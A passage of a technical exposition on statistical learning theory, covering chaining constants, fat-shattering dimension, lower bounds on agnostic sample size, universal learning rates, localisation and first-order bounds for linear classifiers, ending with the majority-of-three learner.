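| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard theorem, with the logarithm | 3.95 | 0.131 | 105,000 | |
| Chain starting at 1/1,024 | 5.2 | 0.172 | 135,000 | 250,000 |
| Rebeschini's integral | 17 | 0.56 | 1.3 million | e^144 |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | 60 | 1.99 | 16 million | e^1799 |

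With C = 60, the bound on the complexity is 1.99, although no class of binary classifiers has a complexity above 1. The bound becomes tighter than the standard theorem only beyond e^1799 examples per unit of VC dimension, far more than could physically exist. Mathiasen and colleagues had no reason to look for a smaller constant, because their theorem concerns orders of magnitude, for which any finite constant is enough.

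The large values of C come from how people write the proof, not from chaining itself. With C = 5.2, the log-free bound overtakes the standard one at about 2.7 million examples for linear classifiers on 10 features. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 3.39 million examples with the log-free bound and 3.44 million with the standard one. For a gap of 0.001, the figures are 339 million and 459 million. Haussler's own covering bound is slightly smaller than (4e²/ε)^d, and using it lowers C to 4.8 for d = 11. At the running example's sample size of 10,000, the bound with the logarithm is still smaller.

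No proof could lower C below about 1.6 for all classes. If n/d points lie on each of d separate lines, and H consists of all classifiers that apply an independently chosen threshold on each line, then H has VC dimension d. Its complexity is the sum of d random-walk maxima, which is about 1.6 sqrt(d/n). With d = 11 and n = 10,000, the complexity is 0.052, while the standard theorem's bound is 0.131.

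### Real-valued functions

The VC dimension does not apply directly to learners that produce scores, and the usual substitute is the fat-shattering dimension. It depends on a scale γ > 0 and ignores variations in the scores smaller than γ. A class F of real-valued functions fat-shatters the points x_1, …, x_m at scale γ if there are levels r_1, …, r_m such that, for every way of marking each point "high" or "low", some f in F satisfies f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ/2 at every high point and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ/2 at every low point. The dimension fat_γ(F) is the size of the largest set that F fat-shatters at scale γ. For functions with values 0 and 1 and γ = 1, it is the VC dimension.

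Let the class contain all nondecreasing functions from the real line to [0, 1]. To fat-shatter m points, it must include, for each pair of neighboring points, a function that is high at the left point and low at the right one. Since the functions never decrease, consecutive levels r_i must be at least γ apart, so at most 1/γ levels fit in the interval. The dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and grows without limit as γ shrinks.

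Whether chaining succeeds depends on how fast the dimension grows as the scale shrinks. Bartlett and Mendelson consider classes whose dimension at scale γ is at most a multiple of γ^(−p). They bound the Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs with normally distributed numbers. If p is below 2, the complexity is of order 1/√n, as for a class of finite VC dimension. If p is above 2, the fine scales dominate the sum and the bound weakens to order n^(−1/p). At p = 2 all scales contribute about equally and the bound gains a factor of log² n. Linear scores w · x, with w and x of length at most W and X, are a case of p = 2. For them the factor is again an artifact, since the direct calculation gives WX/√n.

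Suppose we know the dimension at only one scale, d = fat_γ(F). Then no sample, however large, can guarantee an error much below γ. For example, let F be the class of all functions from an interval to the numbers strictly between −γ/2 and γ/2. Their values always differ by less than γ, so the class fat-shatters no points at that scale. But for any sample, some function in F is close to −γ/2 on every sampled point and close to γ/2 everywhere else, so its sample average is almost γ below its mean. The best guarantee we can hope for is an error of γ + ε, where ε falls as the sample grows.

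Alon and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this is achievable at the same price as for binary classes. For functions with values between −1 and 1,

n = O( (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² )

examples guarantee that every sample average is within γ + ε of its mean, with probability at least 1 − δ. For every d and γ there is a class that needs this many, up to a constant factor. Earlier results had achieved half of this. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice had the right sample size, but with an error of Cγ + ε for some C > 1, and Aiyer and colleagues had the right error but extra logarithms in the sample size.

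The constant in front of γ matters here because more data cannot reduce it. Covers of size independent of n exist only down to a distance of about γ/2, so the chain has to stop there. In Dudley's integral, stopping at distance α adds 4α. With α = γ/2 and the factor of 2 from symmetrisation, the error would be 4γ.

Part of the loss comes from choosing the covers at different scales independently. Two successive approximations may then lie on opposite sides of the function they approximate. Near the end of the chain both are about α away from it, so they can be 2α apart, and the steps stop getting shorter. Alon and colleagues choose the covers jointly, at the cost of making them larger, so that successive approximations approach each other. Their version of the integral is

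α + (32/√n) ∫ from 0 to 1 of sqrt( log N_2(α + t²) ) dt,

with coefficient 1 on α. That is the smallest possible coefficient, because the class of all vectors with entries ±α has complexity exactly α, and the zero vector alone covers it at distance α.

The proof also needs covers at distances just above γ/2, which Alon and colleagues build by repeated correction. Given an approximation to a function, they mark each input where the approximation is too low or too high by at least γ/2, and leave the others unmarked. The resulting patterns form a binary class with gaps, whose VC dimension is at most d, and a cover of this class supplies a short list of corrections. Haussler's bound fails for classes with gaps, whose covering numbers can be as large as (1/ε)^(cd log(1/ε)) for a constant c > 0. Alon and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form. At distance γ/2 + ε, the logarithm of the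 final cover's size is at most a constant times d log³(e/ε). Like the extra factor in Dudley's bound, these logarithms depend on ε, not n, so the integral stays finite and the sample size contains no logarithm of 1/ε.

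## Lower bounds and the role of the data distribution

Chaining removed the logarithm and gave a bound of order sqrt(d/n). We cannot improve this order without assumptions on the data, because every class of VC dimension d has Rademacher complexity of this order under some distribution.

### Data on a shattered set

Let H shatter the points z_1, …, z_d, and let each input be one of these points, chosen with equal probability. Each point then appears about n/d times in the sample. Let T_j be the sum of the random signs that belong to the copies of z_j. Then

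Σ σ_i h(x_i) = Σ T_j h(z_j).

Because H shatters the points, some classifier gives every z_j the sign of T_j, so the supremum over H is Σ |T_j|. Each T_j is the end point of a random walk of about n/d steps, and its mean distance from 0 is about sqrt(2/π) · sqrt(n/d). Adding up d such distances and dividing by n gives

R_n(H) ≈ 0.8 sqrt(d/n).

In the running example this is 0.026, about a fifth of the standard theorem's 0.131. Khintchine's inequality avoids the normal approximation. It guarantees that the sum of m random signs is on average at least sqrt(m/2) from 0, with equality for two signs. If every point appears exactly n/d times, the complexity is therefore at least 0.7 sqrt(d/n), however small n/d is. Finch (2004), in *Moments of Sums*, credits the best constants in Khintchine's inequality to Szarek and Haagerup. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) applies the same repetition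 of points to real-valued functions. With the definition of fat-shattering used above, it gives a complexity of at least about 0.4γ sqrt(fat_γ(F)/n).

Other distributions can give a particular class a higher complexity. If a tenth of the inputs lie on the positive half of each coordinate axis, linear classifiers on 10 features can act as the independent thresholds on separate lines from the discussion of chaining constants, because the classifier that predicts +1 when w · x ≥ 1 has a threshold at 1/w_i on the i-th axis. The complexity is then about 0.05, so the standard theorem's 0.131 is at most 2.6 times too large for the worst distribution.

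Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the inputs. Every classifier then has a true error of 0.5, and the mean largest gap is exactly R_n(H)/2, because the labels act as the random signs. For the ten half-lines, the mean is 0.025 and the gap is below about 0.03 in 95% of samples, while the standard theorem gives a bound of 0.143.

### Biased coins

A large gap between training error and true error does not by itself prevent learning. When the labels are fair coin tosses, every classifier has true error 1/2, so the excess error is zero whichever one the learner picks. A lower bound on the excess error requires a distribution under which some classifiers have lower true error than others, but by too little for n examples to identify them reliably.

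Let the inputs again be uniform over d points z_1, …, z_d shattered by H. The label at z_j is s_j with probability (1 + b)/2 and −s_j otherwise, where the sign s_j is unknown to the learner and b > 0 is a small bias. The best classifier predicts s_j at every z_j, and H contains it. Predicting −s_j at one point adds b/d to the error, so the learner's excess error is b times the fraction of points where it does this.

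Now choose the signs s_j by independent fair coin tosses. The labels at the other points contain no information about s_j, so the learner can do no better than take the majority of the n/d or so labels at z_j. In those labels, s_j leads −s_j by b(n/d) on average, with a standard deviation of about sqrt(n/d). Writing b = t sqrt(d/n), the majority is wrong with probability Q(t), the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The mean excess error is therefore about

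t Q(t) sqrt(d/n).

As t grows, each mistake adds more to the excess error, but mistakes become rarer. The product t Q(t) is largest at t = 0.75, where it equals 0.17. This value is an average over all 2^d sign patterns, so for every learner, at least one pattern gives a mean excess error at least that large.

The argument applies to randomised learners. It also applies to improper learners, which may return a classifier outside H, because only the predictions at the d points matter and H already contains a classifier for every labelling of those points.

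In the running example, b is 0.025, so each label is right with probability 51.25%. Each point has about 909 labels, and the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by 23 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Even the best learner mislabels 2.5 of the 11 points on average, and its mean excess error is 0.0056.

The bad distribution depends on the learner. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, Zhang (2019) warns against looking for one distribution that defeats every learner. None exists, because for any distribution there is a trivial learner that ignores the data and always returns the best classifier for that distribution.

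Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, calculated the smallest mean excess error that a learner can guarantee over all distributions on d points, when H contains all 2^d labellings. As n/d grows, it approaches 0.16997 sqrt(d/n), and ERM attains the same limit however it breaks ties. The constant is accurate even for tiny samples, since the coin argument gives 0.168 for 5 examples and two points, and 0.175 for 50 examples and twenty points. For every other class of VC dimension d, the result is a lower bound, because the class includes all labellings of some d points. The largest value of the constant over all classes is unknown, and Kontorovich and Pinelis consider an exact calculation beyond current methods.

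They also corrected a theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's widely used textbook, which states that an excess error of ε requires 8d/ε² examples. Because of a mistake in the calculation, the proof supports only d/(512ε²). The bound of 8d/ε² can't be right, because it would mean that with 10,000 examples and 11 shattered points, every learner has some distribution on which its excess error is above 0.09 with probability at least 1/8. Its expected excess error would then be at least 0.011, twice what ERM achieves.

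### The agnostic sample size

For a mean excess error of at most ε, a learner needs about 0.029 d/ε² examples. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples needed also depends on δ, even for a class of two classifiers. Suppose all inputs are the same point, H contains classifiers that disagree there, and the label is +1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Choosing the wrong label gives an excess error of 2ε. The majority of n labels is wrong with probability roughly exp(−2nε²), so a failure probability of δ requires on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

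Zhang combines the two constructions. For any ε and δ below 1/8, every learner has a distribution on which its excess error is above ε with probability at least δ if the sample size is

n = (1/(16ε²)) ( d/200 + log(1/(16δ)) ).

In the proof, Zhang chooses the bias so that the excess error never exceeds 4ε, then shows that its mean exceeds 1.75ε. The excess error must therefore be above ε with probability greater than 1/4, because otherwise its mean would be at most 4ε/4 + 3ε/4 = 1.75ε.

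The agnostic sample size is therefore at least of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The log-free upper bound shows that ERM achieves this order, so no other learner can improve on ERM by more than a constant factor in the worst case over distributions. The coins make L* nearly one half, and fewer examples can be enough if some classifier in H has a small error. The constant is very uncertain. For linear classifiers on 10 features and an excess error of 0.05, the coin argument requires about 130 examples on average, while the standard theorem with Hoeffding's inequality for the best classifier needs about 127,000 for 95% confidence.

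If d is infinite, no sample size guarantees low error for every distribution. For any n, H shatters some set of 100n points. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed on this set, and let each point have a fixed label that the learner does not know. A learner with n examples sees at most 1% of the points and must guess the labels of the rest, so for some labeling its expected error is at least 0.495, although H contains a classifier with no errors. For distribution-free guarantees, four conditions are equivalent: H has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds, ERM learns H, and some learner learns H. Zhang states this as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

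### Labels without noise

The coin argument seems to rely on noise, since the same input must sometimes have one label and sometimes the other. In many applications, the input determines the label. For example, a sufficiently detailed medical scan either shows an abnormality or does not. A learner can then memorise the label of an input after seeing it once.

Some classes remain hard to learn even with noise-free labels. Suppose we replace each shattered point with a very large set of inputs that the relevant classifiers treat alike, and fix each input's label with one toss of a biased coin. The learner almost never sees the same input twice, so its data look the same as they would with noisy labels. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, report that for every d there is a class that needs on the order of (d +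 log(1/δ))/ε² examples even with deterministic labels.

The number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for linear classifiers, the log(1/δ)/ε² requirement remains. If K is finite, Ben-David and colleagues show that for fixed δ about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes need that many.

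### Data on few points

The lower bounds describe the worst distribution, and other distributions can be much easier. Suppose that the inputs take only k different values, and that value j appears m_j times in the sample. Whatever H is, the supremum of Σ σ_i h(x_i) is at most Σ |T_j|, where T_j now has m_j steps and a mean distance from 0 of at most sqrt(m_j). The sum of k square roots whose squares add up to n is at most sqrt(kn), so

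R_n(H) ≤ sqrt(k/n).

If the inputs take only k values, the Rademacher complexity of any class of binary classifiers on n examples is at most √(k/n), even if the class has infinite VC dimension. For k = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.1, which is less than the 0.131 that the standard VC bound gives for linear classifiers on 10 features.

The complexity can be small even with infinitely many values, if most of them are rare. If value j has probability p_j, the same argument bounds the complexity by (1/√n) Σ sqrt(p_j). For probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is about 2.4, so every class has a complexity of at most about 0.024 for 10,000 examples. The empirical complexity R̂_n(H) reflects how concentrated the distribution is, whereas the VC dimension does not.

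A learner that knows the input distribution can also use a method due to Benedek and Itai, which *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) discusses. The learner builds a cover of H for that distribution and uses the labelled examples only to choose a hypothesis from the cover. If all inputs are the same point, a cover of two hypotheses is enough for any class.

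### Uniform convergence for one distribution

Vapnik and Chervonenkis settled in 1971 exactly which distributions allow uniform convergence. Let N(S) be the number of distinct labellings that H produces on the inputs of the sample S. For a fixed distribution, the largest two-sided gap tends to zero in probability if and only if

E log N(S) / n → 0.

The growth function takes the maximum over all samples of size n, while this condition takes the mean over samples from one distribution.

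The sufficiency of the condition follows from results already proved here. Massart's lemma bounds the empirical Rademacher complexity of H on a sample S by sqrt(2 log N(S)/n). The mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean, so R_n(H) is at most sqrt(2 E log N(S)/n). If the condition holds, this bound tends to zero, and symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality then show that the empirical error converges to the true error uniformly over H.

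For the converse, H produces at most N(S)N(S′) labellings on two samples S and S′ combined, so E log N(S)/n has a limit c and is at least c for every n. Suppose that c is positive. Since log N(S) is at most n log 2, it must exceed cn/2 for at least a fixed positive fraction of samples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H shatters at least qn of the inputs in each such sample, where q > 0 depends only on c. For each pattern of random signs on those inputs, H contains a classifier that matches it. With this choice of classifier, the shattered inputs contribute at least q to the expected correlation with the signs and the other inputs contribute zero, so the empirical complexity is at least q. Hence R_n(H) does not tend to zero, and by the reverse symmetrisation inequality neither does the mean two-sided gap.

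Whether uniform convergence holds for convex polygons, whose VC dimension is infinite, depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are uniform on a circle, polygons shatter every sample, so the ratio log N(S)/n is always log 2 and uniform convergence fails. If the inputs are uniform in a square, uniform convergence holds. We can prove this by cutting the square into r² equal cells. The boundary of a convex polygon crosses at most about 4r cells, and all points in any other cell get the same label. The crossed cells contain about 4n/r of the n sample points, so log N(S) is at most about (4n/r) log 2 plus a term that does not grow with n. The limit of the ratio is therefore at most (4 log 2)/r for every r, so it is 0.

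A second paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1981) extended the condition to real-valued functions. According to *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* (2025), uniform convergence holds if and only if the covering numbers on the sample grow more slowly than exponentially in n. For classes of finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds even when the examples are strongly dependent. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010) proves this for every stationary ergodic process, meaning one whose distribution does not change over time and whose long-run averages converge to their expected values. But for such processes the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no bound in terms of n and d is possible.

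For a single distribution, uniform convergence and learning are no longer equivalent. Uniform convergence fails for the class behind Franc's memorising learner, whose gap is 0.8 at every sample size. But every classifier in the class has the same true error, so any learner that returns one of them has zero excess error.

### A fixed distribution and a growing sample

In the coin argument, the mean excess error is largest when the bias is 0.75 sqrt(d/n), so the worst distribution changes with the sample size. In practice the distribution usually stays the same while the sample grows. The table shows the mean excess error of the majority rule on 11 points, first with the bias fixed at the worst value for n = 10,000, and then with the worst bias for each n.

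| n | Bias fixed at 0.025 | Worst bias for each n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.00022 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 × 10^−16 | 0.00056 |

For every fixed bias the excess error eventually falls exponentially, but the worst case over all biases falls only like 1/√n. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, built a theory of what a learner can achieve on every fixed distribution. A class is universally learnable at rate R if one learner has a mean error of at most C·R(cn) for all n on every distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They considered the realizable case, in which H contains classifiers with arbitrarily small error, and proved that for a class of at least three classifiers the best possible rate is one of three:

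- exponential, e^(−n);
- linear, 1/n;
- arbitrarily slow, meaning that for any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, every learner has a distribution on which it does no better than that rate infinitely often.

Thresholds illustrate the first two. Suppose that the inputs and thresholds are whole numbers, and that inputs are labelled −1 below the threshold and +1 from it upwards. For a fixed distribution, only finitely many inputs lie below the smallest one labelled +1, and each input that can occur has a fixed probability. The chance that a sample of size n misses any of the possible inputs up to and including that one therefore falls exponentially with n, and once the sample contains them all, the learner makes no mistakes. If the inputs are real numbers, there can always be unseen inputs close to the threshold with a total probability of about 1/n, so the best rate is linear. Both classes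 have VC dimension 1.

A class of infinite VC dimension can be learned at an exponential rate. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs form separate blocks, with k inputs in block k, and each classifier outputs +1 on some subset of a single block and −1 everywhere else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no distribution-free guarantee exists. But one positive example identifies the block, which leaves only finitely many possible classifiers.

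Two kinds of tree determine the universal rate of H. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with one branch for each label, and every finite path from the root must agree with some classifier in H. The rate is exponential if and only if H has no infinite Littlestone tree. Thresholds on the real line have one, because there is always another number between any two. A VC-Littlestone tree differs in that the root has one input, each node at the next level has two, then three, and so on, with a branch for every combination of labels. If H has an infinite VC-Littlestone tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow. Linear classifiers on 10 features have an infinite Littlestone tree, because they include the thresholds on a single feature. They have no infinite VC-Littlestone tree, because its deeper nodes would be shattered sets larger than their VC dimension of 11. Their universal rate is therefore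 1/n.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, removed the assumption that H contains nearly perfect classifiers. For infinite classes, the rate at which the excess error falls still depends on the same trees. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate can be arbitrarily close to exponential, but only finite classes achieve an exponential rate. If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VC-Littlestone tree, as with linear classifiers, a single learner has excess error that falls faster than 1/√n on every distribution, but no specific faster rate holds for all distributions. If H has an infinite VC-Littlestone tree, learning can again be arbitrarily slow.

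ERM is not always optimal for universal rates. Bousquet and colleagues give classes that can be learned at an exponential rate but on which some versions of ERM are arbitrarily slow. Their optimal learners instead combine the predictions of strategies for infinite games. Universal rates also provide no guarantee for a given sample, because the constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a learner's error after 10,000 examples has begun to fall exponentially or is still close to the worst case.

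## Small error rates, where the logarithm can be real

In the coin argument, even the best classifier errs almost half the time. When some classifier in H is nearly always right, learning can be much faster, because the frequency of a rare event varies little from one sample to the next. The training error of a fixed classifier with true error L has standard deviation sqrt(L(1 − L)/n). With 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 for L = 0.5 and about 0.001 for L = 0.01.

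Hoeffding's inequality misses this because its proof bounds each factor by exp(s²/8), which covers the worst value of L. If we keep L in the calculation, the factor is at most exp(Ls²/2), and the same steps give

P( L(h) − L̂(h) > ε ) ≤ exp( −nε²/(2L(h)) ).

In the running example, a classifier with a true error of 0.01 has a gap of at most 0.0024 with 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012. A classifier with true error L makes no training mistakes with probability (1 − L)^n ≤ exp(−nL). So with probability at least 1 − δ, either it makes a mistake or L is at most log(1/δ)/n, which is 0.0003 here. A union bound over a million classifiers raises this to 0.0017, compared with 0.029 for the earlier bound.

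### Bounds that shrink with the training error

For an infinite class we can use the ghost sample again. Suppose that some consistent classifier, one with no training mistakes, has a true error above ε. By Chebyshev's inequality it makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the ghost sample with probability at least one half, provided n ≥ 8/ε. All its mistakes among the 2n examples then lie in the ghost half. A random split puts k given mistakes there with probability at most 2^(−k). A union bound over the labellings of the 2n examples gives a total probability of at most 2Γ(2n)2^(−εn/2), so with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent classifier satisfies

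L(h) ≤ (2/(n log 2)) ( log Γ(2n) + log(2/δ) ).

For linear classifiers on 10 features, this bound is 0.028, about a fifth of the 0.143 from the standard theorem. It is of order d log(n/d)/n instead of sqrt(d log(n/d)/n).

Training errors above zero need a bound that interpolates between the two. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found one by dividing each gap by sqrt(L(h)), which puts classifiers with rare and frequent errors on the same scale. In its usual modern form, every h in H satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

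L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ 2 sqrt( L(h) ( log Γ(2n) + log(4/δ) ) / n ).

Solving for L(h) gives these bounds on the gap in the running example.

| Training error | Standard theorem | Weighted bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.143 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.085 |
| 0.3 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.161 |

The weighted bound is the smaller of the two for training errors below about 0.38. It still contains the full logarithm at every error rate, though, even where chaining removes it. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, state the sharper version, which they derive from a 2001 result of Li and colleagues. For n at least a constant times d + log(1/δ), every h in H satisfies

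|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ c ( sqrt( L̂(h) ( d log(e/L̂(h)) + log(1/δ) ) / n ) + ( d log(n/d) + log(1/δ) ) / n ),

where c is an unspecified constant. Bounds of this kind, whose size depends on the error rate, are called first-order bounds. For a training error near one half, log(e/L̂) is about 1.7 and the bound has the log-free order sqrt(d/n). As the training error falls, the logarithm grows back, and for a consistent classifier only the additive term d log(n/d)/n is left.

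### Localisation

Such rates rely on localisation. The Rademacher complexity of H is measured over the whole class, including classifiers that err half the time and that no sensible learner would return. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) point out in *Local Rademacher Complexities* that a bound built on this global quantity can't fall faster than 1/√n. They instead use the complexity of a small part of the class, such as the classifiers with true error at most r.

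Restricting the class in this way shrinks both the deviation term and the complexity. The deviation term shrinks because we can replace McDiarmid's inequality with one due to Talagrand that takes the variance of the losses into account. For r = 0.01 in the running example, the term is about 0.0024 instead of 0.012. The complexity shrinks because a classifier with error at most r has a loss vector with at most about rn ones, so all these vectors lie close to the zero vector.

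The chaining argument now shows where the logarithm comes from. For the whole class, the chain can start at coarse covers with few members. For classifiers with error at most r, the first step is already as short as sqrt(rn), but its cover at distance r has up to (C/r)^d members. Massart's lemma bounds that step by a multiple of

sqrt( r d log(C/r) / n ),

and the finer steps add only a constant factor. There are no cheap coarse scales left to average over, so log(1/r) stays.

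This expression equals r at a value r* of order (d/n) log(n/d), which is the additive term of the first-order bound. Above r*, the fluctuations are smaller than the errors, so training error and true error agree up to a constant factor. Below r*, a training error of zero doesn't distinguish a perfect classifier from one with true error r*.

To cover all error rates at once, the proof uses a technique called peeling. It cuts H into slices with true errors between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, and applies a union bound over the slices. The proof allows slice i a failure probability of about δ/i², which adds 2 log i to log(1/δ). The term d log(e/L̂) is already of order di in that slice, so the union bound doesn't change the order of the error bound.

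The method can also work from the data. Bartlett and colleagues describe an earlier procedure by Koltchinskii and Panchenko for classes H that contain a perfect classifier. It bounds the error of consistent classifiers with the complexity of the whole class, recomputes the complexity using only classifiers whose training error is at most twice that bound, and repeats. With 10,000 examples, five rounds are enough. The constants are again a problem. One version of the theorem in Bartlett and colleagues bounds the true error by 2L̂ + 1,408r* plus a confidence term, and this bound is vacuous in the running example even if r* is as small as d/n. Using the complexity of a slightly larger class reduces the 1,408 to 12.

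Rare errors are only one way to get a small variance. For excess error, what matters is the difference between the losses of h and of the best classifier h*, and this difference is zero wherever the two agree. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, accordingly describe localisation as the fact that only the vicinity of the best classifier affects how hard learning is. Suppose that h* is the best possible classifier for the distribution and that every label agrees with it with probability at least (1 + b)/2. Massart and Nédélec proved that ERM then has an excess error of order

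(d/(nb)) log(nb²/d) + log(1/δ)/(nb).

With b = 0.5, up to a quarter of the labels are wrong, yet this expression is about 0.012 in the running example, compared with 0.033 for sqrt(d/n). This fast rate does not apply in the coin argument because the bias there shrinks as n grows.

### Collecting coupons

The logarithm in d log(n/d)/n is not an artifact of the proof, unlike the one that chaining removed. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely points, all truly labelled +1, and H contains every classifier that labels at most 10 of them −1. This class has VC dimension 10. In a sample of 4,605 examples, each point has about a 1% chance of never appearing, because (1 − 1/1,000)^4,605 is about 0.01, so about 10 points remain unseen. A classifier that labels those points −1 makes no training mistakes but has a true error of about 0.01, while d/n is only about 0.002.

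This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take far longer to find than the first. If N is the number of points, then d of them are still unseen after about N log(N/d) draws, and the worst consistent classifier has error

d/N = (d/n) log(N/d).

For N/d = 100, the logarithm is 4.6, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.002 and 0.01.

A similar calculation produces the logarithm under the square root. In a sample of 100,000 examples from the same 1,000 points, each point appears 100 times on average, but the ten least frequent appear only about 74 times each. A classifier that labels those ten −1 has a true error of 0.01 and a training error of 0.0074, a gap of 0.0026. The expression sqrt(L̂d/n) is 0.0009, and including the factor log(e/L̂) under the root raises it to 0.0021.

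In this example, a learner that prefers classifiers with few −1 labels would answer +1 everywhere and avoid the error. Changing the class prevents this. The new example has ten more points that never occur in the data, and H contains the classifiers that label exactly ten of the 1,010 points −1. The true classifier labels the ten extra points −1, so the learner sees only +1 labels. After 4,605 draws, about 20 points are missing from its sample, ten by chance and ten because they never occur, and it cannot tell which are which. If it must return a member of H, it labels ten of the missing points −1. On average, about five of those are missing only by chance, so its error is about 0.005. A learner that may return a classifier outside H answers +1 everywhere and makes no mistakes.

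Whether a class has this problem depends on how many ways its classifiers can differ from one another on a single point. Hanneke and Yang measure this with the star number s. It is the largest number of points for which H contains a classifier f and, for each point, another classifier that disagrees with f there and on none of the others. According to Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke, every consistent classifier has an error of order at most

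(d/n) log( min(n, s)/d ) + log(1/δ)/n,

where the first logarithm counts as at least 1. In the 1,000-point example s is 1,000, and the formula gives 0.01, the error we found directly. Thresholds on a line have s = 2, because only the two points next to the threshold can change label alone, so their consistent classifiers don't pay the logarithm.

### Linear classifiers with and without an offset

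The 1,000-point example uses an artificial class, so it leaves open whether the logarithm is real for linear classifiers. Linear classifiers can't reproduce the example directly, because a hyperplane can't in general separate an arbitrary ten points from the rest of a large set. Kontorovich and Larsen instead group the features in pairs and, for each pair, place k points evenly around the unit circle in the corresponding plane, with all other features zero. For any choice of at most one point per circle, some linear classifier labels the chosen points −1 and all the others +1. If the chosen point on a circle is at angle θ, the classifier's weights on that pair of features are −cos θ and −sin θ, and its offset is slightly less than 1. The chosen point then scores just below zero, and its neighbours score above zero.

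With 10 features there are five circles. If each has 400 points and we draw 10,000 examples, an average of 2.7 points per circle remain unseen, so a consistent classifier can usually mislabel one point on every circle. On average, the worst consistent classifier has a true error of about 0.0023, roughly twice d/n. The theorem extends this to any number of features from two up, showing that for some distribution, with at least constant probability, some consistent linear classifier has error of order d log(n/d)/n. A second theorem gives a matching lower bound for the square-root term, so the first-order bound is tight for linear classifiers, up to constants.

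This holds for linear classifiers with an offset, the threshold in the running example. Without an offset, the boundary must pass through the origin. In three or more dimensions the order is the same, because a feature that always equals 1 can serve as the offset. But in the plane the logarithm disappears. A point's label depends only on its angle, and each classifier labels a semicircle of angles positive. If we rotate the true boundary in one direction, the rotated classifier disagrees with the true one on a pair of opposite wedges, which grow as the rotation continues.

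Take the smallest rotation for which these wedges have probability at least ε. Any classifier rotated further disagrees with the truth throughout them, so it can be consistent only if the sample contains no point in the wedges, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^n. There are two directions of rotation, so the union bound has two terms instead of one for each labelling, and with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent classifier satisfies

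L(h) ≤ log(2/δ)/n.

For 10,000 examples this is 0.0004. The ghost-sample bound for a class of VC dimension 2 gives 0.007.

With noisy labels, the bound for lines through the origin needs only a very small extra term. Within one slice of the class, where all true errors agree up to a factor of 2, the gap has no logarithm. But combining the slices by peeling now enlarges the bound, because there is no term d log(e/L̂) to absorb the 2 log i. A union bound over about log₂ n slices adds log log n, or 2.2 for 10,000 examples, to log(1/δ). Kontorovich and Larsen prove that no argument can remove this term. Their proof rotates the true boundary by angles that grow geometrically, so that each classifier errs mostly on points that the previous ones get right. This produces about log n nearly independent deviations, and the largest exceeds a typical one by a factor of order sqrt(log log n). They believe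 this is the first proof that a guarantee for all error levels at once must be weaker than a guarantee for one.

### Voting when some classifier is perfect

A uniform convergence bound must hold for the worst consistent classifier, but a learner can return a different one. When H contains a perfect classifier, the lower bound for arbitrary learners is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, without the log(n/d) factor. For more than thirty years nobody knew whether any learner achieved it.

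Letting several classifiers vote can remove the logarithm. For the earlier class that may label up to d of N points −1, suppose we split the n examples into three equal blocks, train a consistent classifier on each, and predict by majority. The majority errs on a point only if at least two of the three classifiers do. A classifier can err on a point only if the point is not in its block, which has probability at most q = exp(−n/(3N)), and it errs on at most d points in total. If p(x) is the probability that it errs on x, then p(x) ≤ q and the sum of the p(x) is at most d, so the sum of the p(x)² is at most dq. Two independent classifiers therefore share at most dq mistakes on average, and the majority vote has an expected error of at most 3dq/N. This bound is largest at N = n/3, where it is about 3.3d/n, so it has no logarithmic factor for any N.

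Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved in June 2026 that the same learner works for every class. Let m = n/3 be the block size, and let G be the set of inputs on which the classifier trained on a block errs with probability more than a. Such a classifier has an average error above a on G. But it fits the block's examples that fall in G, about m·P(G) of them, so the ordinary bound for consistent classifiers limits how many there can be. The result is

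P(G) ≤ (160/(am)) ( d log(e/a) + 1 ).

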